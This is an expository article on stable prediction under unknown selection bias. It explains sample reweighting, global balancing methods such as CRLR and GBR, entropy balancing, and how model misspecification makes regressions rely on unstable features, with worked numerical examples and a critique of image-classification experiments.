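# Stable prediction under unknown selection bias: causal regularisation and sample reweighting

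## The problem: one biased training sample and unknown test data

Stable prediction is the task of learning, from a single training sample, a predictor whose error stays low and roughly constant on data from other populations. Ordinary training often fails at this because the predictor may rely on a feature that is correlated with the outcome in the training sample but not elsewhere. *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2018) and *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) proposed weighting the training examples so that the features become balanced against one another, and fitting the predictor on the weighted data. A family of methods has grown from this approach.

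Shen and colleagues illustrate the failure with a dog classifier. Most of its training photographs show dogs on grass, so it gives grass features large weights. It then recognises a new dog on grass but misses a dog in snow. To measure this effect, they took ten categories from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million tagged images, and sorted each into five contexts (for dogs: grass, beach, car, sea and snow). They trained on three contexts, in shares of 66, 17 and 17 per cent, validated on the fourth and tested on the fifth. On dogs, logistic regression reached an accuracy of 0.565 and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.370. On churches, where training and test pictures differed much less, it reached 0.760 and 0.637. Churches may also be easier to recognise, so the gap doesn't measure the bias cleanly. Stronger evidence of the bias is that many of the five features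 logistic regression ranked highest in each category lay on the background.

Models trained on tabular data have the same problem. Suppose a model learns to predict cancer survival at a hospital where richer patients live longer. If it relies on income, it will make poor predictions at a second hospital where income has little to do with survival.

### Environments, selection bias and covariate shift

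An environment is one joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of the features $X$ and the outcome $Y$. Examples are a single hospital or one age group of an app's users. The training sample comes from a single environment, but the predictor will later be used in others.

Selection bias is a difference between a sample and its population that arises because inclusion in the sample depends on the features, the outcome or both. The causes are often mundane. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) mentions the cost of acquiring and labelling data. Shen and colleagues call the bias agnostic when its form is unknown at training time, with no test data available and no labels for the environment each training sample came from. This rules out domain adaptation, which uses test data to adjust the model, and methods that compare several labelled training environments.

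Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of $X$ while the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ stays the same. In symbols, with "tr" for training and "te" for test,

$$P^{te}(X,Y) = P^{te}(X)\,P^{tr}(Y\mid X).$$

*A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition that the training and test distributions have the same support, meaning that the same values of $X$ can occur in each. The photograph experiment may not meet this condition, since its test context never appears in training.

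Selection bias and covariate shift overlap but are not the same. If a hospital admits patients based only on age and income, and the records contain both, patients with identical records have the same survival odds inside and outside the sample, so the result is covariate shift. If a registry loses track of patients who die, inclusion depends on the outcome, and the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ can change.

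### Stable and unstable features

Kuang and colleagues divide the features into two groups, $X = (S, V)$. The stable features $S$ determine the expected outcome in the same way in every environment. The unstable features $V$ add nothing to the prediction of $Y$ once $S$ is known, though they may correlate with $Y$ in a given sample. The assumption behind the division is that, for every environment $e$,

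$$P(Y^e = y \mid S^e = s, V^e = v) = P(Y^e = y \mid S^e = s) = P(y \mid s).$$

The left equality makes $V$ redundant given $S$. The right one makes the link from $S$ to $Y$ the same everywhere, which is why $P(y\mid s)$ carries no superscript. Together they let one factor the joint distribution as

$$P^e(s,v,y) = P^e(s,v)\,P(y\mid s),$$

where only $P^e(s,v)$ may vary. All the change between environments is then covariate shift, and a predictor that had learned $P(y\mid s)$ would be right in all of them. The analyst, however, does not know which columns of the data belong to $S$.

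Both papers of 2018 call the stable features "causal" and the others "noisy". Kuang and colleagues concede that "structural" would sometimes be the better word: ears, noses and whiskers mark a cat in any photograph. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, speak of stable and unstable features and weaken the assumption to expectations,

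$$\mathbb{E}(Y^e\mid S^e=s, V^e=v) = \mathbb{E}(Y^e\mid S^e=s) = f(s),$$

which is enough when the aim is to predict the mean outcome. They also assume that the data contain all the stable features.

The assumption permits three relations between $S$ and $V$. Take the stage of a tumour at diagnosis as $S$ and survival as $Y$.

- **$S$ and $V$ are independent.** The weekday of the first appointment has no bearing on stage or survival. If the sample shows a link, chance or selection produced it.
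- **$S$ causes $V$.** The stage decides which ward a patient goes to. The ward then predicts survival because it reveals the stage, and a hospital that assigns wards differently will break the pattern.
- **$V$ causes $S$.** Income affects how early doctors find the tumour, and the stage affects survival. A free screening programme in another city would cut the link between income and stage while leaving the link between stage and survival intact.

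In the third case, income affects survival through the stage. So when the papers describe $V$ as having no causal effect on the outcome, this has to mean no direct effect.

None of the three relations has an arrow between $V$ and $Y$. A record of hospice care, which results from approaching death, would not qualify as an unstable feature, since it predicts death even among patients at the same stage. Hidden causes can also make a feature in $V$ predictive among such patients. Kuang and colleagues write the outcome as $Y = h(g(S) + \epsilon)$, where $h$ turns a continuous score into 0 or 1 and $\epsilon$ represents everything unrecorded. Suppose smoking is part of $\epsilon$ and is correlated with occupation, a recorded feature in $V$. Occupation then helps to predict survival even when the stage is known, by an amount that may vary from city to city. They therefore require $\epsilon$ to be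 independent of $V$ given $S$. The guarantee needs one more condition, that $\epsilon$ has the same distribution in every environment and at every value of $s$.

The assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject. One training sample cannot confirm it, because it concerns environments that nobody has observed yet.

### Weighting when the test distribution is known

Statisticians had an answer to covariate shift well before 2018, for the case where the test distribution is known. It goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), and it weights each training sample by the ratio of test density to training density,

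$$\delta(x) = \frac{p^{te}(x)}{p^{tr}(x)}.$$

Samples of a kind that is rare in training and common at test time count for more. The justification is an identity that Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state for any integrable function $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{te}\{g(X,Y)\} = \mathbb{E}_{tr}\{\delta(X)\,g(X,Y)\}.$$

It holds because the two joint densities share the factor $p(y\mid x)$, so multiplying the training density by $\delta(x)$ gives the test density. If $g$ is a model's loss, the weighted average loss on the training sample is an unbiased estimate of the test loss for any fixed parameters.

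In an invented example, patients under 60 make up 80 per cent of the training sample and 50 per cent of the test population. The weights are $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for the younger patients and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for the older ones. A model has an average loss of 0.10 on the younger patients and 0.30 on the older ones, so its test loss is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.20$. The unweighted training loss is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.14$, which is below the test loss. The weighted training loss is $0.8 \times 0.625 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 0.30 = 0.20$, which equals the test loss.

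Even here, a few samples with very large ratios can dominate the fit and inflate its variance. Zhang and colleagues reduce this effect by raising the ratios to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting).

The larger obstacle is estimating the numerator of $\delta$, which requires at least unlabelled samples from the test population (in the example, the ages of the patients at the second hospital). Under agnostic selection bias there are none, so Xu and colleagues conclude that importance weighting does not carry over directly. For a predictor meant for many hospitals, weights that suit one may also be wrong for the next. The methods that began in 2018 still use weights but compute them from relations among the training features, without any test distribution.

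### Average error and stability error

With no test distribution to aim at, one needs another standard of success. Kuang and colleagues use two numbers, computed over a set $\mathcal{E}$ of test environments with a dataset $D^e$ from each:

$$\text{Average error} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}} \text{Error}(D^e),$$

$$\text{Stability error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|-1}\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\bigl(\text{Error}(D^e)-\text{Average error}\bigr)^2}.$$

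These are the mean and the standard deviation of the model's error across environments. The stable prediction problem is to use a dataset from one training environment to learn a model for which both are small across unknown environments. The error on each dataset can be any suitable measure. Kuang and colleagues (2020) used the root mean square error.

A low average error can hide a large error in one environment. Suppose a predictor has errors of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.50 at four hospitals. Its average error and stability error are both 0.20. A second predictor, with errors of 0.21, 0.22, 0.23 and 0.22, has an average error of 0.22 and a stability error of about 0.008. Ranked by average error alone, the first predictor comes out ahead despite failing badly at the fourth hospital. The average also depends on which environments the evaluator includes. Adding more hospitals that resemble the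 training hospital would lower the first predictor's average further.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) reports the maximum error as well as the mean and standard deviation. In one test with 15,000 training samples, an ordinary neural network had a mean error of 0.221, a standard deviation of 0.080 and a maximum of 0.331, so its error in the worst environment was about 1.5 times its average.

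A low stability error is also inadequate as a sole criterion, because a model that is equally bad in every environment scores zero. Researchers can compute both measures only after fitting the model, on environments held back or constructed for the purpose, so a good score is evidence only about the kinds of shift those environments contain.

### Why ordinary training fails at all

The stability assumption makes it puzzling that the dog classifier relies on grass. Under that assumption, the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ never changes, and empirical risk minimisation, the usual practice of minimising the unweighted average loss, is meant to learn that very relation. If it succeeded, a shift in $X$ would do no harm, because the predictor would be right at every value of $X$ that occurs.

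*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that weighting by the density ratio is asymptotically optimal when the statistical model is misspecified, but that uniform weights, equivalent to no weighting, are asymptotically optimal when the model is correct. Zhang and colleagues find the same for linear regression. If the true relation is linear in the chosen terms, every power of the density ratio leads to the same coefficients in the limit, and only the variance differs. The problem must therefore come from a misspecified model or limited data.

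Model misspecification means that the fitted model class does not contain the true relation, for example when a linear model omits an interaction between two stable features. The best available approximation then depends on where the training data lie. An unstable feature that correlates with the omitted term can get a nonzero coefficient even though it has no effect of its own. This coefficient improves predictions on data that resemble the training sample but distorts them where the correlation is different. Kuang and colleagues (2020) therefore accept that their weighted model may do worse than a standard one on data similar to the training sample.

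The other source is too little data for the number of features. Kuang and colleagues (2018) note that ordinary least squares recovers the relation well enough when there are a few discrete features and a large sample. When there are many features but only a few matter, the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, can still recover it. But when there are many stable features relative to the number of samples, the lasso drops some that matter, and the coefficients it keeps depend on how the kept and dropped features vary together in that one sample. More records from the same hospital would ease this shortage but would not supply a term that the model lacks.

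## Global balancing: one set of weights for all features

Causal inference already had a way to compute weights without the test distribution. Researchers use these weights to estimate the effect of one treatment, such as a vaccine, from records of people who chose whether to take it. The 2017 and 2018 methods extend the technique from one treatment to every feature in the data.

### Balancing for a single treatment

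Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a flu vaccine keeps people out of hospital. Older people are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall seriously ill, so age is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. In an invented example, 60 per cent of the vaccinated and 30 per cent of the unvaccinated are over 65. Among the vaccinated, 8 per cent of the older people and 1.5 per cent of the younger ones go to hospital. Among the unvaccinated, the rates are 10 and 2 per cent. The vaccine helps both age groups, yet the overall hospitalisation rate is 5.4 per cent for the vaccinated and 4.4 per cent for the unvaccinated.

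Reweighting the unvaccinated removes the distortion. Each older person gets a weight of $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and each younger person gets $0.4/0.7 \approx 0.57$. The weighted group then has the same age mix as the vaccinated, and its hospital rate is 6.8 per cent. On this comparison, the vaccine lowers the rate by 1.4 percentage points.

With dozens of characteristics, we can't read the weights off a table like this. The traditional method estimates the propensity score $e(x)$, the probability that a person with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment, and weights each untreated person in proportion to $e(x)/(1-e(x))$. Athey, Imbens and Wager (2016), in *Approximate Residual Balancing*, warn that when the estimated score is close to one, small errors in it can have large effects, because the formula divides by $1-e(x)$.

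Balancing methods skip the score and look directly for weights that make the means equal. Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, proposed one of the best-known versions. Write $T_i = 1$ if person $i$ received the treatment and $T_i = 0$ if not, and let $\bar X_t$ be the mean of the characteristics among the treated. Entropy balancing solves

$$\min_W \sum_{i:T_i=0} W_i\log W_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i:T_i=0} W_i X_i = \bar X_t,\quad \sum_{i:T_i=0} W_i = 1,\quad W_i\ge 0.$$

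The quantity to minimise is smallest when all the weights are equal, so the method picks the most even weights among those that match the means. Adding squared characteristics to $X$ makes the weights match variances as well. Solving the problem with Lagrange multipliers gives weights proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot X_i)$ for some vector $\theta$, which is also the form of $e(x)/(1-e(x))$ when a logistic model describes who gets the treatment. *Entropy Balancing is Doubly Robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2017) uses this connection to show that, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the logistic model of the treatment or a linear model of the outcome is right.

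It may seem surprising that equal means are enough. Suppose the outcome without treatment is linear in the characteristics, $Y = X\cdot\beta$ plus noise. The weighted average outcome of the untreated then misses its target by

$$\Bigl(\bar X_t - \sum_{i:T_i=0} W_iX_i\Bigr)\cdot\beta$$

plus an average of noise. If the means match, the first part is zero whatever $\beta$ is. The researcher doesn't have to know $\beta$ or model the treatment correctly. If the outcome is not linear, equal means may leave a bias.

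Matching every mean exactly requires enough people. As Athey and colleagues note, when there are more characteristics than untreated samples, in general no weights can do it. Their own weights trade balance against size:

$$\min_W\;(1-\zeta)\,\|W\|_2^2+\zeta\,\Bigl\|\bar X_t-\sum_{i:T_i=0}W_iX_i\Bigr\|_\infty^2 .$$

The weights are nonnegative, sum to one, and are each at most $n_c^{-2/3}$, where $n_c$ is the number of untreated samples. The norm with the subscript $\infty$ is the largest mean difference on any characteristic, and $\zeta$, by default 0.5, sets the trade-off between the two terms. To correct for the remaining imbalance, the method fits a lasso to the outcomes of the untreated and applies the weights to its residuals. The error of the result is at most the largest remaining imbalance times the summed absolute error of the lasso's coefficients, plus weighted noise. Because the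 imbalance and the coefficient error are multiplied, neither has to be tiny for their product to be small.

In both methods the weights depend on the characteristics and the treatment alone. Nobody looks at the outcomes to compute them.

### Every feature as the treatment

A researcher who uses these methods knows which column is the treatment, but in stable prediction nobody knows which features matter. So Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *On Image Classification*, treated each feature in turn as the treatment and the others as confounders. They called the method Causally Regularised Logistic Regression (CRLR) and published it at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2018. One could compute separate weights for each of the $p$ features, but a single predictor needs a single weighted sample, so CRLR uses one weight vector $W$, chosen to balance all the features as well as possible.

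Let $X_j$ be the column of feature $j$, with entries 0 and 1, and let $X_{-j}$ be the table of features with that column set to zero. The balancing loss is

$$L_{\text{bal}}(W)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{X_{-j}^{\top}(W\odot X_j)}{W^{\top}X_j}-\frac{X_{-j}^{\top}(W\odot(1-X_j))}{W^{\top}(1-X_j)}\right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first fraction is the weighted mean of the other features among samples with $X_j = 1$, and the second is their weighted mean among samples with $X_j = 0$. Choosing $W$ to make this loss small is global balancing. When the loss appears as a penalty in the training of a predictor, it is the causal regulariser.

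For the dog photographs, Shen and colleagues aim to give pictures of dogs on grass, on a beach and beside a car nearly the same total weight. A classifier trained on the reweighted sample gains little by relying on grass. However, the method gets no labels for these contexts and can only balance the visual features, so it separates dogs from grass only to the extent that different features represent them.

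A little algebra shows what the loss measures. For features $j$ and $k$, the difference between the two weighted means equals

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_W(X_j,X_k)}{\operatorname{Var}_W(X_j)},$$

the weighted covariance of the pair divided by the weighted variance of $X_j$. The loss is therefore zero exactly when no pair of features has any weighted covariance. For binary features this makes every pair independent, but it doesn't make all the features jointly independent. Take three features that occur in the combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with a quarter of the weight. Every pair is independent and the loss is zero, although any two of the features determine the third. Kuang and colleagues note that one can add products of features to the table, which extends the balance to such combinations at the price of many more columns.

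Even without products, global balancing imposes one condition for each pair of features, $p(p-1)/2$ in total, whereas balancing a single treatment imposes only one for each other feature. With 1,000 samples, 45 features already give 990 conditions for 1,000 weights. With more features than that, exact balance is generally impossible, and the method can only make the loss small.

### Weights that balance everything

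Kuang and colleagues prove that, for binary features, suitable weights do exist in a large enough sample if overlap holds. Overlap is the condition that each value of a feature occurs with positive probability at every combination of the others. The weights are

$$W_i=\frac{1}{P(x_i)},$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability of the whole combination of features that sample $i$ has.

The proof first shows that all $2^p$ combinations have positive probability. By overlap, changing a single feature of a combination that occurs gives another that also occurs, and a series of such changes can reach any combination. In a large sample, a share $P(x)$ of the samples has the combination $x$, and each of them has weight $1/P(x)$, so every combination has the same total weight. Of the $2^{p-1}$ combinations in which feature $j$ is 1, exactly half have feature $k$ equal to 1, so the weighted mean of feature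 $k$ is one half. It is also one half among the combinations in which feature $j$ is 0, so all the differences in the balancing loss are zero.

These weights achieve more than the loss requires. If all combinations carry equal weight, the features are jointly independent. The weights also depend only on $x$, so they leave the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ as it was. Together with the stability assumption, this cuts the link between the unstable features and the outcome:

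$$P(y\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,P(s\mid v)=\sum_s P(y\mid s)\,P(s)=P(y).$$

The middle step uses the independence of $S$ and $V$ in the weighted data.

An invented sample of 100 units illustrates the effect. It has one stable feature $S$ and one unstable feature $V$, which agree in 80 of the units. The outcome $Y$ depends on $S$ alone, with $P(Y=1\mid S=1)=0.9$ and $P(Y=1\mid S=0)=0.1$.

| $S$ | $V$ | Samples | Weight $1/P(x)$ | Total weight |
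|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.5 | 100 |

Before weighting, $V$ looks like a good predictor. Among the 50 samples with $V=1$, the expected number with $Y=1$ is $40\times0.9+10\times0.1=37$, so $P(Y=1\mid V=1)=0.74$, while $P(Y=1\mid V=0)=0.26$. The mean of $V$ is 0.8 where $S=1$ and 0.2 where $S=0$, and the mean of $S$ differs in the same way between $V=1$ and $V=0$, so the balancing loss is $0.6^2+0.6^2=0.72$. After weighting, all four means are 0.5, the loss is zero, and $P(Y=1\mid V=1)$ is 0.5, while the relation between $S$ and $Y$ is unchanged.

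Weighting reduces the effective sample size. The weights sum to 400 and their squares to 2,500, so the effective sample size is $400^2/2500=64$. Balance alone doesn't determine the weights, because the loss is zero whenever $S$ and $V$ are independent in the weighted sample, whatever their frequencies. For example, weights of about 1.31 for the cell (1,1), 2 for the two mixed cells and 0.19 for (0,0) also balance the features, with an effective sample size of 66.7.

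With enough data, a logistic regression on both features would not need the weights, because it would estimate that $V$ adds nothing once $S$ is in the model. The weights matter when something, such as a penalty on the coefficients, keeps the regression from recovering the true relation. Suppose both features are standardised and a linear model is fitted to the expected outcomes by least squares. The coefficients are 0.4 for $S$ and 0 for $V$. If 0.5 times the sum of squared coefficients is added to the mean squared error, the coefficients in the unweighted sample, where the features have a correlation of 0.6, become about 0.24 and 0.06, so the model relies partly on $V$. In the weighted sample they are about 0.27 and 0. The penalty still shrinks the coefficient of $S$, but it no longer makes the model rely on $V$.

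The example depends on overlap. If the cell (0,1) were empty, no weights could bring the loss to zero, and it would shrink only as nearly all the weight moved to the ten samples in (1,0). Real data often have empty cells, for instance when two features exclude each other. Having many features also leaves cells empty. Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 combinations, while the largest simulated datasets that Kuang and colleagues used with twenty features had 4,000 samples. They call overlap a strong assumption, concede that exact balancing weights are not available when $p$ is large, and bound the imbalance that remains in a finite sample.

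### The objective and its optimisation

Nobody knows $P(x)$ in practice, and estimating it for so many combinations is hopeless. CRLR finds the weights by numerical optimisation instead, together with the coefficients $\beta$ of the predictor. It minimises

$$\begin{aligned}
J(W,\beta)={}&\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\log\bigl(1+\exp((1-2Y_i)\,x_i\beta)\bigr)+\lambda_1L_{\text{bal}}(W)\\
&+\lambda_2\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i^2+\lambda_3\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2+\lambda_4\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|+\lambda_5\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i-1\Bigr)^2
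\end{aligned}$$

over all $\beta$ and all non-negative $W$. The terms do the following.

- The sum over $W_i\log(\dots)$ is the logistic loss with each sample multiplied by its weight. The factor $1-2Y_i$ is $-1$ for $Y_i=1$ and $+1$ for $Y_i=0$, which makes the logarithm equal to minus the log of the probability that the model gives to the true label.
- $\lambda_1L_{\text{bal}}(W)$ is the causal regulariser.
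- $\lambda_2\sum_i W_i^2$ discourages large weights. If the weights sum to one, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, so this term directly penalises a small effective sample.
- $\lambda_3\sum_j\beta_j^2+\lambda_4\sum_j|\beta_j|$ is the elastic net, a common guard against overfitting. It shrinks the coefficients and sets some of them to zero.
- The last term keeps the sum of the weights close to one. Without it, the optimiser could drive the loss to zero by shrinking all the weights. The causal regulariser would not prevent this, since multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the weighted means as they are.

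Global Balancing Regression (GBR), which Kuang and colleagues presented at KDD in 2018, has essentially the same objective. They write it as the weighted logistic loss subject to upper bounds on the five other quantities, a form that Shen and colleagues also give. Kuang and colleagues add the theory above, tests on simulated data and WeChat advertising records, and a deep version that compresses the features first.

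No formula gives the minimum, so CRLR alternates between two updates. With $W$ fixed, finding $\beta$ is a logistic regression with sample weights and an elastic net penalty. Shen and colleagues solve it by proximal gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the smooth part of the objective and then shrinks the coefficients towards zero. With $\beta$ fixed, they update $W$ by gradient descent and choose each step size by line search. CRLR repeats the two updates until the objective stops falling or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

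The weights must not become negative. To ensure this, the algorithm writes each weight as a square, $W_i=\omega_i^2$, and optimises $\omega_i$ without any constraint. The substitution has a side effect. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\omega_i}=2\,\omega_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial W_i},$$

so a sample whose weight reaches zero has a zero gradient and can't come back, and one with a weight close to zero recovers only slowly. The objective is also not convex in $W$ and $\beta$ together, so different starting values may lead to different weights.

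Each round takes time proportional to $np^2$, because the algorithm takes each of the $p$ features in turn as the treatment and computes weighted means of up to $p$ others over $n$ samples. With 1,000 images and 500 features, one evaluation of the balancing loss takes about 250 million multiplications, which is easy for a computer. With 50,000 features, it would take ten thousand times as many. Updating $\beta$ only takes time proportional to about $np$.

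### When the weights also minimise the prediction loss

CRLR also differs from single-treatment balancing in that its weights depend on the outcomes, because $W$ appears in the prediction loss. The derivative of that loss with respect to $W_i$ is the loss of sample $i$, as the gradient that Kuang and colleagues give for the deep version shows. A gradient step on $W$ therefore takes the most weight from the samples that the current model predicts worst, which shifts the weighted sample towards cases that are easy to fit.

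The causal regulariser cannot prevent this drift between samples with the same features, because it depends only on $X$ and moving weight from one such sample to another leaves the balance unchanged. In the four-cell example, the 40 samples in the cell (1,1) include 36 with $Y=1$ and 4 with $Y=0$. Under the correct model, each of the 36 has a loss of $-\log 0.9\approx0.11$ and each of the 4 a loss of $-\log0.1\approx2.30$. Suppose the regulariser holds the total weight of the cell at 0.25. Equal weights would be 0.00625 each. Minimising the weighted loss plus $\lambda_2\sum_i W_i^2$ with $\lambda_2=200$ instead gives about 0.0068 to each of the 36 and 0.0013 to each of the 4. The weighted share of $Y=1$ in the cell rises from 0.90 to 0.98. If $\lambda_2$ is below about 158, the four samples with $Y=0$ get no weight.

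This damage is serious because the method relies on $P(y\mid s)$ staying the same everywhere. The next update of $\beta$ fits the distorted sample, which makes the exceptions stand out more, so the next update of $W$ takes more weight from them. The elastic net slows this process by keeping the coefficients small. The penalty on the size of the weights can stop it, but only if $\lambda_2$ is large. Kuang and colleagues show results for their deep version with the corresponding multiplier between 0.0001 and 1, on weights that also sum to about one. Values in that range would hardly resist the drift in the example. An algorithm that runs for a limited number of rounds may stop before the drift becomes severe, so the example shows a risk in the objective, not a fault in the published results.

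Shen and colleagues defend joint optimisation with an experiment in which CRLR did much better than a baseline called Two-Step. Two-Step uses balancing to select causal features, then fits a logistic regression to those features alone, without balancing weights. The experiment did not test the natural alternative, which is to learn the weights from $X$ alone, freeze them, and fit the predictor on the weighted data with all its features.

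An old argument for the separation comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, whom Athey and colleagues cite. He holds that analyses are more credible if researchers choose the weights without looking at the outcomes, as they would have to in a randomised experiment. Kuang and colleagues partly adopt this separation in their theoretical analysis. They alternate the updates for a while, then fix $W$ and train only the rest of the model. Their bound on the risk applies to this fixed-weight variant. Fixing $W$ prevents the prediction loss from changing it further, but doesn't remove the influence the loss has already had.

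Later methods differ in whether they optimise the weights and the regression jointly. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020) still do, but the algorithms that Xu and colleagues analyse first learn the weights from the features and then fit a weighted regression, so the drift cannot occur.

### Tests on photographs

Shen and colleagues tested CRLR on their YFCC100M photographs, which included 462 to 1,090 images per category. They represented each image with 500 binary features called visual words. To obtain these, they placed a grid of points on each image and described the area around each point with SURF, a standard hand-designed summary of local brightness patterns. They then grouped the descriptions from all images into 500 clusters, one for each feature. A feature is 1 if the image contains a description from its cluster.

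The baselines were logistic regression with and without an $L_1$ penalty, a support vector machine, Two-Step, and a neural network with three hidden layers of 128 units. In the main test, which used the unseen fifth context, CRLR had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories. The table shows six of them.

| Category | Best baseline | Its accuracy | CRLR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Support vector machine | 0.586 | 0.727 |
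| Cat | Logistic regression | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| Bird | Logistic regression | 0.629 | 0.657 |
| Car | Logistic regression | 0.709 | 0.729 |
| Church | Two-Step | 0.767 | 0.779 |
| Bridge | Logistic regression | 0.644 | 0.617 |

Only the gain on dogs is large. The results have no error bars, and the test sets are small. The fifth context has 190 pictures of dogs and 81 of churches, plus the pictures without the object. If a test set had 400 images, an accuracy of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.024, so the gains on cars and churches and the loss on bridges could be due to chance. Accuracy rose in nine of the ten categories, which is better evidence than the result for any single category.

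The pattern across categories also fits the theory. Shen and colleagues measured each category's bias by the distance between the average features of its training and test images. Categories with a larger distance tended to have a larger relative gain in F1. Dogs had the greatest distance and a gain of about 50 per cent over the best baseline, while churches had little bias and no gain. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers ten categories and the paper describes the correlation as holding "to some degree".

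F1 generally rose more than accuracy. On birds, accuracy went from 0.629 to 0.657 and F1 from 0.414 to 0.564. On bridges, accuracy fell while F1 rose from 0.450 to 0.472. A classifier that makes more positive predictions would produce this pattern, because it finds more of the true objects but also produces some false positives. Part of the gain may therefore come from making more positive predictions rather than from ignoring the background.

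The same doubt applies to another test, in which a quarter of the training images showed the object but the share in the test set varied from 10 to 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, CRLR had an average F1 of 0.73 and the baselines about 0.58. Shen and colleagues explain that ordinary classifiers trained mostly on negative examples give too few positive answers. That is plausible, but a change in the share of positives is not a covariate shift, and the balancing theory gives no reason to expect an advantage. Lowering the baselines' threshold for a positive answer would have been a useful check.

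In a milder test, the training and test images came from the same three contexts, and only the proportions varied. CRLR's lead over the support vector machine was largest when the dominant training context was rare in the test set. When the proportions matched, the two methods performed almost equally, so on these images the weighting did little harm to performance even without a shift to correct.

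The features that CRLR ranked highest give more direct evidence. For dogs, they were on the nose, ears and fur, while many of the features that logistic regression chose were not. CRLR still used some background features for trains. Shen and colleagues suggest that the training images of trains had little bias, which would leave the causal regulariser with little to correct.

All these results use hand-designed features, which were already outdated for image recognition in 2017. Shen and colleagues left out convolutional networks, the standard method at the time, because a few thousand images are too few to train one from scratch, and one already trained on millions of other images, such as AlexNet, would have had an unfair advantage. Excluding pretrained networks is fair when evaluating CRLR as an algorithm, but someone who needs a dog classifier can use one. The experiments don't show whether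 reweighting 500 visual words would beat a pretrained network, or whether reweighting would improve the network's own features.

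## Decorrelation when the model is misspecified

The global-balancing methods of 2018 handle only binary features and a binary outcome, and their theory does not cover a misspecified model. Kuang and colleagues (2020) address both limitations. They consider a linear regression that omits part of the true relation, and look for weights that prevent the regression from using an unstable feature as a substitute for the missing term.

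### How an omitted term gives weight to unstable features

Suppose that in every environment

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + V\beta_V + \epsilon,\qquad \beta_V = 0,$$

where $g$ collects the nonlinear terms and interactions, and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of the features. The analyst regresses $Y$ on $S$ and $V$ and omits $g$. Least squares picks the coefficients that leave the residuals uncorrelated with every feature in the regression. Written out for features with mean zero, and without the noise, which averages out in a large sample, this condition gives

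$$\hat\beta_V = \beta_V + (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top g(S) + (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top S\,(\beta_S-\hat\beta_S),$$

$$\hat\beta_S = \beta_S + (S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top g(S) + (S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top V\,(\beta_V-\hat\beta_V).$$

Since $\beta_V$ is zero, every other term in $\hat\beta_V$ is error. The term with $V^\top g(S)$ is nonzero when $V$ correlates with the omitted part of the outcome. The term with $V^\top S$ carries errors in the estimated stable coefficients into $\hat\beta_V$.

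Each equation contains the error of the other, so it helps to solve them in a small case. With one stable and one unstable feature, each of variance 1, and a correlation of $\rho$ between them,

$$\hat\beta_V=\frac{\mathbb{E}[V g(S)]-\rho\,\mathbb{E}[S g(S)]}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation between $V$ and $S$ is harmless by itself, because $V$ gets no weight if $g(S)$ is uncorrelated with both features. The problem arises when $V$ carries information about $g(S)$ that a linear function of $S$ does not. The formula also shows that bringing $\rho$ to zero may not be enough to remove the weight on $V$, because $\hat\beta_V$ then equals $\mathbb{E}[V g(S)]$.

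In an invented example, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent, each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $Y = S_1+S_2+S_1S_2$ without noise. The unstable feature $V$ equals $S_1S_2$ in 80 per cent of the training samples and $-S_1S_2$ in the rest. A linear regression on the three features gives $S_1$ and $S_2$ their correct coefficients of 1, but gives $V$ a coefficient of $0.8-0.2=0.6$ because $V$ is the only feature correlated with the omitted interaction $S_1S_2$. The table shows how the mean squared error changes with the rate of agreement between $V$ and $S_1S_2$.

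| Share of samples with $V=S_1S_2$ | Regression with $V$ | Regression without $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (training) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.08 | 1.00 |

Using $V$ reduces the error when the agreement is above 0.65 and increases it below that. At an agreement of 0.2, the error is more than three times its training value. The regression without $V$ also omits the interaction, which gives it an error of 1, but this error is the same at every level of agreement.

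### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

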